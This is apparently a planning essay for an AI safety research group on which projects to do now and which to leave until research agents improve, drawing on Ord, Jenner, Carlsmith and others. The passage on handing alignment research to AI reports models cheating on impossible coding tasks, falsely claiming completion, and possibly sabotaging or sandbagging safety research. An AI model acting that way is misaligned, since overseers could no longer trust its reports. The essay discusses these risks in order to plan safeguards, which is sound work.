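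*Should we just wait for research systems/models to get better?*, a forum post on automating safety research, suggests writing a detailed proposal for an engineering-heavy project and then doing other work until agents can carry out the plan. In its example, a team would need seven months to complete a big project if it started now. If the team instead spends six months on ten small projects first, better agents let it complete the big one in two, so it finishes all eleven in eight months. The numbers are invented, and the plan fails if the small projects depend on the big one.

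A group can postpone the engineering and still practise with the agents. The post quotes a rough calculation by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who imagines one year in which AI speeds up safety work threefold and another in which it speeds it up tenfold. Those two years would add 11 years' worth of work at today's pace. He would expect to lose about half of this to safety precautions, the difficulty of speeding up safety work, and delays in fitting the new systems into existing projects. A group that has already organised its code and data for agents should lose less to those delays.

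### What the arithmetic leaves out

The formulas give a month of work the same value whenever it happens. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord argues that timing can change this value tenfold or more, and describes one reason to work later and four to work sooner.

The reason to work later is nearsightedness. People see distant problems poorly, so they may spend years on the wrong risk, on the wrong approach to it, or on something that others would have done anyway. Ord thought specific research done early could easily have less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later. When he wrote, surveyed experts gave 2040 as their median date for roughly human-level AI, 26 years away. But nearsightedness depends on how much will change, and the number of years is a poor measure of that. If AI progress goes ten times as fast, a two-year grant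 could span as much change as Ord was imagining for two decades.

Course setting is best done early, because a group wastes less effort if it discovers sooner that it is heading the wrong way. For example, the group could spend its first month asking the people who would use its results whether they want them. Ord's reasoning implies that a month spent this way is worth most at the start.

Self-improvement also belongs early, since a skill learned in the first month helps for the rest of the project. Ord limits this to improvements that last and need little upkeep. Learning to design a fair experiment qualifies, but learning the quirks of one version of an agent probably doesn't, because the next version will have different ones.

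Ord's fourth consideration is growth, meaning that early work increases the amount of work available later. He suggests that an hour spent recruiting people to a cause could produce a hundred hours of later work. But some of his examples are too slow for this group. Money in the stock market might take two or three decades to double, and a doctoral student recruited in 2026 may become productive only as the grant ends. Ord also warns that a movement can lose its values or collapse if it grows too quickly.

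The last consideration is serial depth, the number of steps that have to happen one after another. For Project 2, the group might draft a standard for explanations, ask colleagues to apply it to difficult cases, and revise it after they disagree. If each round takes two months because people need time to read and argue, six rounds take a year, however many agents the group has. Ord was least certain about this consideration, and the business examples he knew of involved a couple of years at most, which is a small part of a 26-year plan but as long as this entire grant.

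Some data also have to be collected at the time. A commenter on *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025), a forum post, gives the example of research on ageing, which relies on following slow changes in the same people for years. AI may one day analyse such data very quickly, but it can't recover measurements that nobody took.

**Deadlines** can outweigh any saving in labour. Suppose Project 3 would take nine months if the group started now, or three months if it waited a year for agents that could plant the errors and run the reviews. If a laboratory decided in month 12 whether to rely on AI-produced research, starting now would deliver the tests three months before the decision, while waiting would deliver them three months too late to inform it.

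The decision also depends on competition, because if AI makes Project 1 four times as fast for this group, it probably does the same for its rivals. A group that starts now and finishes in month 12 is only three months ahead of a rival that starts in month 12 with the better tools. That lead may justify a year of work for a doctoral student who needs to publish first, but a funder who only wants the result to exist has much less reason to pay for it.

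Finally, people learn by doing the work. Mollick spent much of a decade building games that teach business skills. Later, a large part of what had needed custom software took only a prompt to a language model. He concluded that he could have waited, but that he could never have written those prompts without first building the games by hand. He uses the term "learning trap" for the risk that someone who waits until AI can do a task may not know enough to direct it. He suggests treating a project done mainly for learning as an experiment and focusing less on the finished product.

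### Whether early work adds or multiplies

Once agents do most research, the value of the group's present work will depend on how it combines with the agents' work. In *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* (2025), Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel contrasts two simple models. In the additive model, people do some of the research, AI does more, and only the total matters. In the multiplicative model, people increasingly direct and judge the AI's work, so the better they understand the subject, the more useful work they get from the AI.

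Test material built now for Project 3 could simply add to the total. If the group makes 200 faulty experiments by hand this year and agents make 20,000 next year, the group will have made about 1% of them and might as well have waited.

Project 2 could be multiplicative. If agents produce 1,000 explanations of a model's behaviour, but researchers can tell whether an explanation is good in only 10% of cases, they get 100 reliable judgements. If the group's standard raises that share to 30%, they get 300. With 10,000 explanations, the same standard adds 2,000 reliable judgements instead of 200, so early work becomes more valuable as AI labour grows.

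*Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* extends this to research that people have no hope of finishing in time. People can still use an unfinished research agenda to guide the work of future AI systems, and without one, they would have to rely more on the systems' own judgement. This applies mainly to theory that is far from practical use, such as the study of what an agent is and how it should make decisions.

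Critics of both posts doubt that human understanding will limit progress for long. One critic of Gietelink Oldenziel expects the shortage of expert supervisors to end soon, after which people will be unable to use the most powerful systems safely and so won't be able to use them at all. This critic thinks the group should work on ways to oversee AI in general, which would help with everyone's research problems. Gietelink Oldenziel answers that nobody can measure how safe such oversight is without the basic research it is supposed to make possible.

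An unfinished research agenda may also be misguided, and future AI systems could then entrench the mistake. One critic guesses that short timelines reduce the value of long-term theoretical work by about a factor of ten, and suspects that the researchers doing that work like the multiplicative argument because it justifies what they already do.

Commenters on *Short Timelines* disagree about whether people outside AI companies will have the systems and chips to carry out a good research agenda, or whether company leaders will decide which research gets done. In 2025, one commenter argued that competition would keep models almost as good as the best on sale. This looks less certain now that Kirgis and colleagues have been unable to use Anthropic's strongest model for their study.

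The experiments by Chen and colleagues provide some evidence for each model. Giving the agents human ideas to start from made no difference to their results, as the additive model predicts when agents can test plenty of ideas themselves. But the benchmarks people chose beforehand affected the value of everything the agents did, as the multiplicative model predicts.

Early work keeps some value under the additive model too, because the later AI work may not arrive in time. In a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, Ord considers a topic with a 50% chance of receiving more than a hundred times as much work before anyone needs the answer, and a 50% chance of receiving hardly any more. Working on it now is worth about half as much as it would be if no AI help were coming. If the chance of the extra work is 90%, working on it now is worth about a tenth as much. Since projects often differ in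 value by more than a factor of two, he treats the prospect of later AI work as one consideration in choosing a topic, not as a reason to rule it out.

The group could test which model fits its own work by giving agents the same task several times, providing its notes and draft standard in only half the runs. If people who don't know which runs included this material can't tell the results apart, it probably isn't improving the agents' work yet.

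## Which research to do now and which to leave

Erik Jenner, an AI safety researcher, came to worry that he was working on his topic at the wrong time. As a doctoral student at UC Berkeley, he was studying how to notice when a model reaches an answer by an unusual internal route. Much of the work was experimental, and future AI could probably do a good part of it. He also thought people might not strictly need the results to use the first AI systems capable of such research safely. If he was right on both counts, he had a good reason to leave the work until AI could speed it up.

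Postponing a project makes sense only if both conditions hold. Agents may soon do much of Project 3, but its deadline is too early for the group to wait for them. Postponing a project that AI won't speed up saves no labour, even if nobody needs the result soon.

Jenner thought two kinds of work were better to do now. One is developing dependable techniques for using early automated researchers safely, such as control evaluations, which test whether a company's safeguards would hold even if its AI system worked against them. The other is work that is needed to align later systems but that early AI will help with least. Ideally, this work would also create tasks that AI can do. His example, which closely matches Project 2, is defining what makes a good explanation of a model. AI may be poor at this, but once people have a definition, AI could search for explanations that meet it.

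| | Laboratories need it before they rely on automated researchers | Laboratories can do without it until afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to automate** | Do as much as the deadline requires, using agents. Project 3: making faulty experiments, running reviews, counting the errors caught | Leave it. Project 1: more efficient training |
| **Hard to automate** | Do it first. Project 3: deciding which errors are realistic | Start now if it opens up work that AI can do. Project 2: a standard for explanations |

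Project 3 appears twice because agents can do most of the work but people have to decide what the tests should contain. The group should therefore spend its time choosing the errors and let agents produce the test material.

Project 2 could move to the left-hand column. If a laboratory plans to use explanations of its model's behaviour to decide whether to trust the model, it needs a standard for good explanations first. The group can ask the laboratory whether it plans to do this.

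The bottom right cell also contains plenty of work that isn't worth starting. One way to judge a project is to ask what the group could give agents to do once it's finished. After Project 2, for example, the group could have agents produce a thousand explanations and rank them by the new standard. A theory that gives agents nothing new to do is less worth the group's time, unless people need it for its own sake.

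### Jenner's two counterarguments

One of Jenner's two objections to his own rule is that people find it hard to develop concepts without experiments, so some experimental work may be worth doing now even if AI could do it more cheaply later.

Interpretability is a good example. Researchers thought they had found precise features inside models, such as one that meant "God". According to *The Story So Far*, closer inspection showed that such a feature might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or to text with no logical connection to the idea. Methods that had worked on artificially simple models failed on real ones, and different teams got different maps of the same model. A group that spent two years refining a definition of "feature" without looking at real models could have missed these problems.

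The objection changes how the group should do Project 2 but doesn't rule the project out. Jenner pointed out that experiments done to support conceptual work differ in type and amount from experiments that are the main product. The group could apply each draft of its standard to a few real models, see where the standard gives absurd answers, and revise it. The group wouldn't need a polished method or a record score, and agents could run most of the experiments.

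His other objection is that he doesn't trust his forecasts of which research AI will automate first. He concluded that researchers should shift their mix of projects somewhat, but probably not make it extremely different from what they would choose if they ignored automation.

*ResearchFlow-Eval* (2026), which scored nine automated research systems, supports this caution. The systems averaged 60.9 points for design and planning but 42.2 for carrying out experiments, and every one did better at planning, which contradicts the usual view that execution is the easy part. Some of the gap came from errors carried over from the systems' own earlier stages. Removing these errors in tests of three systems raised scores, most of all for execution and analysis.

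*Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026) seems to find the opposite, that AI systems differ most from human researchers in a project's earlier decisions. But it compares a system's decisions with those of a particular researcher, when other choices might also have been good, whereas the other evaluation relies on a judge's opinion of plans that might still fail in practice.

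Even experts have trouble judging research plans on paper. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) describes a study in which reviewers rated AI-generated research ideas as more novel than experts' ideas (5.64 versus 4.84). In a follow-up study, people carried out the same ideas to test whether the better-rated ones led to better research. They changed about three experimental details per project but not the proposed algorithms, so any gap between the ratings and the results came from the ideas themselves. High planning scores are therefore weak evidence that AI can already choose good research.

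This makes the rows of the table much more uncertain than the columns. A laboratory should test automated researchers' work before relying on it, whether they arrive in 2027 or 2040. If the group is unsure how soon AI could do a project, it can give more weight to whether anyone needs the result before then.

The rule also leaves out what other people are doing. In *ejenner s shortform*, Jenner lists his decision not to work on AI control as one of his research mistakes. He was quickly convinced that it was important, but assumed that lots of others would be too and would switch to it. He suspects that he was partly looking for a reason not to change his own research. Before dropping a project because it assumes others will do it, the group should find out who they are.

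### Research that has to come first

Jenner also mentioned a stronger reason to do some hard research now: AI may never be able to take over certain safety work unless people first do other work that makes the handover safe.

Bowkis and colleagues describe such a dependence in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. In the plan they examine, each generation of agents helps to produce the evidence that the next one is safe. This process can't establish that the first generation is trustworthy, so people have to do that with whatever methods they have by then. If they get it wrong, the mistake can affect every later assessment.

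Project 3 belongs to this initial work, but researchers disagree about whether Project 2 does. Africa thinks most of the alignment agendas he considers lack precise questions, and that AI can suggest formal definitions but can't yet judge which one captures the real concern. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that people can build good automated alignment researchers without major new concepts, mainly by doing much more of the experimental work they already do. AI could then help with the concepts. If Africa is right, everyone who needs Project 2's definition may have to wait for it. On Carlsmith's view, the project is useful but laboratories could start without it.

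### Handing alignment research to AI

Carlsmith wants to delegate alignment research to AI mainly for speed. If AI accelerates capabilities research while safety depends on scarce, slower human experts, the safety work will probably come too late. He wants AI that can safely do alignment research at least as well as the best people. He thinks this is easier to build than a safe superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) and would help greatly in building one.

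Evaluation is the difficulty he discusses at greatest length. People can judge research by examining the result or how it was produced. A reader of a physics textbook can work through the equations, or rely on the authors' reputation and peer review. With a colleague's work, reviewers usually do both. They look for honest mistakes, and they have good reasons to believe that the colleague isn't hiding any. They have less evidence that an AI system isn't hiding mistakes, so they need to examine its results more thoroughly. Experts also disagree about which existing alignment research is good.

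Bowkis and colleagues explain that alignment results are harder to check than most because developers can't safely give a powerful model the chance to do serious harm and see whether it misbehaves. Developers have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and judge how much they can learn from these about the real case. Later experiments tend to expose bad judgements in physics, but a bad judgement in alignment could lead to the release of a dangerous model before anybody notices the error.

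AI systems already misreport their work. Bowkis and colleagues cite company tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time on impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 claimed to have completed such a task in 29% of samples. People can catch this easily when they know the task is impossible, but other errors may be harder to find. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. Agents can also make mistakes that no person would, such as giving a file a name that reveals to a model that it is being tested.

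A conclusion drawn from many studies can be wrong even if no single study is. Suppose a laboratory initially puts the chance that its next model has hidden harmful aims at 50%, and ten studies each halve the odds. If the studies are independent, the chance falls to about 0.1%. But suppose they all rest on the same theory of how models behave, the theory still has a 10% chance of being wrong after all ten studies, and the studies provide no evidence if it is. The chance of hidden aims is then about 5%, or 50 times as high. Having agents run more studies based on the same theory would hardly reduce that chance.

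All of this would be worse if the AI system had aims of its own. Reviewers who can catch honest mistakes may miss deliberate sabotage. The system could also withhold good ideas, which reviewers can't detect by reading the work it submits. Success in other fields would be less reassuring, because a system might do excellent biology and still undermine safety research. The system might also take other harmful actions while people used it.

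Carlsmith's first reply is that the earliest capable systems might not have such aims. In 2025 he thought it quite unlikely that the models of the time had them. Developers might also be able to detect or prevent them in later systems. As a last resort, developers could use an untrustworthy system only for work they can check very thoroughly, while preventing it from doing harm in other ways. He considers this very dangerous and thinks developers should first look for a different plan. If they did try it, their main goal should be to learn how to rule out such aims in future systems.

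He is more hopeful about the problem of honest errors. He thinks much alignment research resembles ordinary experimental science, which people evaluate fairly well, and that its experiments run faster because they are done on computers. Companies also have to solve similar evaluation problems to automate their own research, so they will spend heavily on them. Once AI can do the experimental work, it could run huge numbers of experiments on ways of checking the rest of alignment research.

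For instance, researchers could put subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and test whether those people catch them with AI help. Or they could keep recent results in a specialised field out of a model's training data, then see whether scientists from outside the field can use the model to reach the same results. Both experiments resemble Project 3, so the group's methods could be useful well beyond its own tests.

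Chen and colleagues' success with agents that fix safety problems supports the optimistic part of Carlsmith's view. But they chose their ten problems partly because benchmarks could show whether a fix worked, so their results provide little evidence about research that depends on human judgement.

Even ordinary experiments need more conceptual thinking than this division suggests. A reader of Carlsmith's essay described two published figures for how long nerve cells take to reabsorb certain chemical signals, about one millisecond and about ten. Repeating the experiments would confirm both figures. The reader's explanation is that one team measured how fast the chemical leaves the gap between cells and assumed the cells were reabsorbing it. Carlsmith replied that once somebody suggests this explanation, an experiment can probably test it. That is true, but somebody has to think of the explanation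 first, and an agent that doesn't could keep measuring the wrong thing precisely.

Practical shortages could also defeat the plan. Alignment is a young field with few good examples to train on and few experts to give feedback. AI does best at tasks that people have worked hard to automate, and they may not put that effort into alignment. Even excellent automated researchers might have too little time before more dangerous systems arrive. Carlsmith's answer is simply that people have to create the data, do the tedious work and hold back AI capabilities for long enough.

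### Whether alignment is inherently harder to automate

Another reader made the more basic objection that capabilities research may simply be easier to automate than alignment research, in which case no amount of effort would remove the difference. Companies can ultimately measure progress in capabilities by revenue, or by how many chips and how much electricity the world produces, but they can judge alignment only through fallible human opinion. A company that fails at capabilities research can also try again, which may be impossible after a serious alignment failure.

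Carlsmith agreed that this is very possible, and called it one reason restraint matters even if people succeed in automating alignment research. Wehner's scores for ten research areas also support this, though they are rough.

The objection matters most for research that nobody can measure. Agents have already made progress on safety problems with good benchmarks, so alignment research as a whole won't necessarily lag behind. But the parts that depend on judgement could fall further behind every year. That possibility makes it more valuable for people to work on those parts now, and it weakens any plan that relies on automated alignment research arriving in time by itself.

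### Preparing the ground for agents

People can try to narrow the gap by making safety research easier for AI to do. Jan Wehner, who made the scores, recommends building benchmarks and experimental set-ups that give clear feedback, writing detailed project proposals, recording failed experiments, and building shared tools.

Good benchmarks take a lot of work to build. Chen and colleagues drew theirs from different sources, accepted each one only after extensive validation, and hid one benchmark per problem from the agents. Their approach suggests the group should reserve some of its faulty experiments for a final test, and vary the kinds of error so that a review tool can't do well by recognising only one kind.

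A precise specification sets out the question agents should answer, the data they should use, the comparison they should make and the result that would count against the idea. Writing one also helps people. Jenner had looked into related work too late several times, and found that drafting a paper outline made him confront how his work would differ. The group could write such a specification for Project 1 before putting the project aside. If the group can't say how it would recognise success, it will find that out in an afternoon instead of after agents have worked for a month.

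Records of failed work take little effort to keep but are easy to neglect. Wehner suggests releasing internal notes, failed experiments and even transcripts of brainstorming sessions, so that developers can train models on them or give them to agents as background. Africa reports that Anthropic attributed the remaining limits on its own automation to agents having too little context and too few tools. The group could write a paragraph about every idea it drops, explaining why it dropped the idea and what would make it worth trying again.

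Chen and colleagues' system is a useful model for these records. Each agent described its method and reasons before training began. The system then locked the description so the agent couldn't rewrite its reasons to fit the result. A second program compared the description with the code and rejected the method if they differed in any important way. With such records, a person can check what agents did without repeating every run.

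Research groups may also have to organise themselves differently. Ben Goldhaber and Jesse Hoogland propose building "research fleets", in which specialised agents do tasks such as searching the literature, running experiments and analysing results, and each researcher manages many of them. They compare this with the industrial revolution, when factories divided a craftsman's work into repeatable tasks instead of building mechanical craftsmen, and then needed new forms of management and quality control. They argue that AI may likewise already be able to do more than research groups are organised to use.

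They recommend that a group start from its existing way of working, automate a piece of it and learn from the mistakes, because there is a risk of theorising too much about an ideal system. They also want researchers to keep reading work written by people before 2023, so that they can still recognise poor AI writing.

Marius Hobbhahn makes a similar distinction in *we should try to automate ai safety work asap*. People can already automate pipelines they have designed themselves, such as a fixed series of safety tests. In 2025 he doubted that AI could automate the research process itself, including coming up with ideas, but thought people could start preparing for systems that would.

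The group can also prepare for automation too early. One advocate of research automation thinks setting everything up could take more than two years, which is longer than the group's grant. Carlsmith warns that people may waste time on automation that would be far easier with slightly better models. The group should build tools that it will use within weeks, and put more effort into test sets and records, which will still be useful when the next model makes the group's current software obsolete.

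Much of this work would also speed up capabilities research. Software that lets agents run safety experiments overnight will usually run other experiments too. Wehner sees a significant risk of this but expects such tools to speed up safety research much more. Carlsmith argues that companies already spend so much on capabilities that safety researchers add comparatively little, and that meaningful safety benefits can easily outweigh what they add.

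Carlsmith's argument is convincing for a small group's scripts, but less so for a tool that every laboratory adopts. The group can reduce the risk by choosing what to publish. A collection of errors that AI reviewers miss mostly helps people who check research, although developers could also train better research agents on it, while a general system for managing thousands of agents helps anyone with enough chips. Wehner also suggests measures with less spillover that companies would have to take themselves, such as using each new model for safety research for a month before using it to improve capabilities, or reserving a fixed share of computing power for automated safety research.

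### What to pay for

Africa advises grantmakers to fund open-ended technical work and formalisation instead of work that only carries out specified experiments. He would hire senior researchers with good taste, and people who are unusually good at directing agents, perhaps because they have managed teams.

In Chen and colleagues' study, model use cost about $4 an hour for each agent, while the human researchers earned $150 an hour. Running five agents for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, less than the $1,200 for one researcher's eight hours on a single idea. These figures exclude computing power for training and the time people spent building the benchmarks. Even so, a grant that mainly pays people to run specified experiments is now hard to justify.

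It is less clear how a funder should recognise judgement. Experts disagree about which alignment research is good, so a funder looking for people with good judgement could easily end up choosing people with good reputations. Africa has low confidence in his own advice to hire many people with good judgement. A funder could ask applicants to predict the results of experiments that are about to finish, which would test part of their judgement.

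Eric Drexler argues in *The Strategic Calculus of AI R&D Automation* that as AI makes research easier, projects will differ less in difficulty but still differ in importance. He therefore recommends that researchers pursue important goals even when these look hard today.

This doesn't follow if AI speeds up every project equally. Suppose an ambitious project is worth 10 units and takes 20 months, while a modest one is worth 3 units and takes 4 months. The modest project produces more per month, 0.75 units against 0.5, and it still would if both went ten times as fast. But suppose each project includes one month of human judgement that AI can't shorten, and only the rest goes ten times as fast. The ambitious project then takes 2.9 months and produces about 3.4 units per month, while the modest one takes 1.3 months and produces about 2.3. Drexler's advice is therefore strongest for projects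 that are hard because they need a lot of execution. It helps little with a project like Project 2, where most of the difficulty is judgement.

He also argues that teams can find out whether a problem has become solvable only by trying it. If the group leaves Project 1, it could still run each new model on the written specification for a day. This would use few resources and would show when the project had become easy.

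In *As AI Lowers the Cost of Research*, the political scientist Ryan Briggs argues that the main shortage will be in checking research and deciding what deserves attention. He writes about social science, where he expects AI soon to do most of the work of checking whether a claim is coherent and was tested properly. Finding out whether the result holds on new data will remain slow, because somebody has to collect the data. A paper's existence will also be weaker evidence that its author thought the question was worth much time, since an agent could produce a hundred studies overnight where one used to take a year.

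AI research has an advantage here because agents can often create new data by training another small model. But only a few companies can repeat an experiment on the largest models, so the shortage Briggs describes will be worst for the results that matter most to them. He recommends that authors state which future data would best test their claims, and that funders look for influential results that nobody has replicated.

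Expert review is scarce and also unreliable. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey of research automation, cites a study in which the scores of two human reviewers had a correlation of only about 0.41. If reviewers' errors are independent, the average score of a panel of *n* has a reliability of

0.41*n* / (1 + 0.41(*n* − 1))

where 1 would mean that a second panel of the same size always agreed with the first. Reaching 0.8 takes six reviewers. At half a day per review, that is three working days for each paper, so an agent that wrote one paper a day would keep three of the group's four members busy with reviewing.

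AI reviewers could help, since their scores in the same study correlated with human scores about as well as human scores did with one another. But the survey lists several biases in AI reviewers, including a preference for long papers and for their own writing. Six copies of one model would also share most of their errors, so their average score would be little better than a single copy's.

A funder who accepts this should include money for checking results in every grant that pays for agents. Otherwise the agents will produce results faster than anyone can check them. *AutoResearch AI* adds that polished output is easy to mistake for sound research, so the lack of checking may not be obvious from the papers.

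### How juniors would learn

The strongest argument against paying only for judgement is that people acquire judgement by doing the hands-on work. A researcher who has spent weeks tracing a surprising result to a mislabelled file will be more suspicious of the next surprising result. If funders stop paying for hands-on work, they save money now but may have too few experienced researchers later.

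The missing generation of senior researchers will be a smaller loss for research if AI has good research judgement by 2029. But if AI can execute research in 2035 and still lacks that judgement, laboratories will need the senior researchers they failed to train. A funder who can't tell which will happen should keep paying for some junior positions, even where agents would be cheaper.

Those positions can involve different work from before. When a reader suggested to Jenner that doing research by hand might help people automate it later, he agreed, but thought research done for this purpose would look different from research done for its results. A junior could run one experiment by hand, then compare it with twenty run by agents. Project 3 would suit a junior especially well because someone who reviews an experiment with planted errors can learn the same day which ones they missed, while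 most researchers wait months or years to find out whether their judgement was good.

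## Planning when the dates are uncertain

The group still has to decide how much effort to put into each project without knowing when automated researchers will arrive. Even forecasters who name a most likely year put most of their probability on other years, so a plan made only for that year would probably be based on the wrong date.

Ord's March 2026 essay *Broad Timelines* uses as an example Kokotajlo's forecast at the time for AI that can match the best human specialists in almost any kind of mental work. Kokotajlo's most likely year was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that such AI would exist by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% range ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. By US presidential term, he gave 28% to the current one, 35% to the next, 13% to the one after that and 24% to all later ones. Someone who prepared only for the most likely term would have had a 65% chance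 of preparing for the wrong one. Kokotajlo has since moved his dates earlier, but he still forecasts a range.

Ord's 80% range for transformative AI runs from 3 to 100 years. He thinks disagreement among experts is a reason for everyone to have a wide range. A forecaster would have to think that equally well-informed people who disagree are almost certainly wrong to justify a narrow one. He also warns against waiting for the uncertainty to clear up, because it probably won't until the events are already happening.

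### Three cases for a doctoral student

Uncertain dates are an even bigger problem for someone at the start of a five-year doctorate. The MIT economist Isaiah Andrews (2026), in *Some Thoughts on AI and Research*, wrote down some advice for his doctoral students in April. He divides the possibilities by how good models become:

- **Case 1:** Models do every intellectual task better than people.
- **Case 2:** Models become excellent at what they already do passably, such as coding, writing and proofs, but stay below good human performance at other things, perhaps including taste and the choice of problems.
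- **Case 3:** Models level off modestly above where they were in April 2026.

Andrews already found Case 3 implausible, and it is harder to defend since OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations in September.

He argues that Case 1 should play little part in choosing what to learn or research, because anything a student invests in now would be worth little in that case. The arithmetic supports him for skills. Suppose skill A is worth 2 units in Case 2 and 1 unit in Case 3, skill B is worth the reverse, and neither is worth anything in Case 1. If the three cases have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, A is worth 0.7 units on average and B 0.5. If the student ignores Case 1, the averages rise to 1.75 and 1.25, but A is still worth 1.4 times as much as B.

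However, this only helps someone who has already decided to stay in research. Some people respond to Case 1 by trying to earn as much as possible now, and Andrews sets that option aside by assuming his students want to finish their degrees. He also gives no dates for his cases. If Case 1 arrives in 2032, a skill that becomes useful next year is worth more than one that becomes useful in 2031, so the fact that Case 1 could come early is a reason to prefer skills that are quick to learn.

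The argument fails for research projects meant to prepare for something like Case 1. The group's tests of AI-produced research would be most valuable if AI took over research soon, provided the tests were ready in time. A planner who ignored that possibility would miss the main reason to do Project 3.

Andrews's advice applies in both other cases. He wants students to experiment with the tools, since nobody has worked out the best way to use them. He suspects that many students use them less than he does, even though he already has tenure. He also thinks the best paid models are much better than the free ones. Avoiding AI is risky because employers and journals compare researchers with one another. If everyone else produces more with AI, the standard rises, and a student who doesn't keep up ends up worse off than if the technology had never existed.

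He treats checking as a core skill, because models produce plausible work with errors that only an expert would notice. He also advises students to reconsider who does what on a project. AI can replace some of a research assistant's work, change how co-authors should divide the rest, and make new projects feasible.

His students, who mostly develop statistical methods, should go to at least one lunch talk and one seminar on applied research every week from their third year to help them choose better problems. In Case 2, a new method is valuable if it solves a problem that applied researchers have now, and published papers may still discuss older ones. The group's equivalent would be regular conversations with people who run agents at laboratories and have to decide whether to believe the results. The group can act on all of this whichever forecast turns out to be right.

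### Long projects and regret

Ord is concerned that people who take early dates seriously will give up on slow work, such as founding a research field, training students or writing a book. He estimates that a book needs about five years to have an effect, and gives transformative AI a one-in-five chance of arriving within that time. A book that would otherwise be worth 100 units is then worth 80, which is still better than a quick project worth 50.

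If AI has a probability *p* of making a slow project pointless before it pays off, the slow project must be worth more than 1/(1 − *p*) times as much as the quick one to be the better choice. That is 1.25 times for Ord's 20%, twice for 50%, and four times for 75%. Ord thinks people's best option is often several times better than their next best. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years, it will still be the best about half the time after they allow for AI.

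The group should use a higher *p* than Ord does for most of its work. His 20% is for AI that transforms the world, but Project 1 loses much of its value as soon as agents can do the same work cheaply, which could happen years earlier.

Ord distinguishes hedging against early dates from betting on them. He recommends that governments, universities and civil society hedge more, by giving early dates somewhat more weight than their probability, because the world would be least prepared then. But he suspects that people who already work on AI risk may be betting on early dates rather than hedging. By 2035, other companies could be leading, models could have a different basic design, and the West could have lost its main supplier of chips. So the group should not build all of Project 3 around the quirks of one company's agents.

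*Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026) lists 14 mistakes that Ord sees people make. One is choosing the plan that minimises regret instead of the one with the greatest expected impact. People can easily imagine feeling foolish if AI made a project obsolete after they had spent four years on it, so they avoid slow projects even when the odds favour those projects. Ord says that feeling like a "chump" afterwards doesn't mean the decision was wrong.

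He thinks somebody should be working on each plausible date, but he doesn't expect each person to hedge against all of them. A researcher who can achieve something this year can concentrate on that, while another with a rare chance to build an institution over a decade can take it. A group of four can apply this by letting its members specialise.

### The case for concentrating on early dates

Planning depends on both how likely each scenario is and how much influence a year of work would have in it, which may be much greater in some scenarios than in others. A post on the blog Multiplier proposes asking when people will make the most important decisions about AI, then adjusting for how much difference one's own work could make to those decisions, an adjustment it calls leverage.

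The post gives two reasons, which it credits to Greenblatt, why leverage is higher if advanced AI comes soon. Few people are working on the problem now, whereas world leaders and many others will probably join in later. It is also easier to aim the work well, because we probably know which companies, techniques and politicians will be involved. The post combines Greenblatt's rough estimates of when the important decisions will happen with leverage weights of its own:

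| Period | Share of important decisions | Leverage weight | Share after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% |

It applies these figures to someone considering a two-year master's degree in 2027 and 2028. The degree would make them 40% more effective from 2029 to 2036 and have no effect after that. Without the leverage weights, going straight to work scores 15 + 25 + 20 = 60, and the degree scores 1.4 × (25 + 20) = 63. With the weights, going straight to work scores 87 and the degree scores 60.

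The weight of 3 comes from a 2024 survey that asked a slightly different question, and the post says the weight could be totally wrong. But going straight to work is still the better option as long as a year before 2029 has more than 1.2 times the leverage of a later one. The weight of 1/3 doesn't affect the comparison, because both options are equally good after 2036.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) disputes the general rule. It compares scenarios in which AI fully automates AI R&D by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. A later date gives people more time to understand the problem and gather money and researchers. Forethought says that the effective altruism community, which funds and staffs much AI safety work, has grown by 10 to 25% a year. At those rates, it would be 2.1 to 6 times as large in 2035 as in 2027.

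Forethought also estimates that a future without an AI takeover would be worth about 30 to 50% more in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one, mainly because a very fast transition makes it more likely that a few people seize power. Someone trying to prevent a takeover should therefore concentrate on 2027 only if they could reduce the risk by at least 30 to 50% more in that scenario. Forethought says it could easily have reached a different ranking if it had made the estimates on another day.

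Its advice depends on what people have to offer. Experienced researchers who can start immediately probably have the most influence if automation comes early, because there would be too little time to train others. Funders can probably do more if it comes around 2035, since large sums take time to spend well. By this reasoning, the members of the group should give more weight to early dates, and their funder should also support some slower work.

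Forethought gives another reason to prepare for early dates. People who do so also build a research community that can move on to other problems if automation takes longer. But some work for later dates also has to start now, because delaying all of it would do some harm.

### Dividing eight researcher-years

A small calculation can bring these considerations together. The numbers are invented, so the group would have to replace them with its own. In the fast scenario, automated researchers arrive before the grant ends in October 2028. In the middle one they arrive between then and 2035, and in the slow one later or never. The table gives the value of one researcher-year spent on each project:

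| | Fast (30%) | Middle (40%) | Slow (30%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project 1: more efficient training | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Project 2: a standard for explanations | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.88 |
| Project 3: tests of AI-produced research | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.97 |

For Project 3, the expected value is 0.3 × 1.5 + 0.4 × 1.0 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.97. Project 1 is worth little in the fast scenario because agents would soon do the same work. Project 3 is worth most in that scenario because laboratories would need the tests during the grant. It is worth least in the slow scenario because today's tests would be out of date when they were needed. The 1.5 already includes the greater influence of early work, so adding a leverage weight would count that influence twice.

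Projects 2 and 3 are both worth 1.0 in the middle scenario, which is the most likely, and differ only in the less likely ones. If the group planned only for the middle scenario, it couldn't choose between them. If it left out the fast scenario, as Andrews suggests students do with Case 1, Project 3 would drop from first place to last, at 0.74, behind Project 2 at 0.91 and Project 1 at 0.77.

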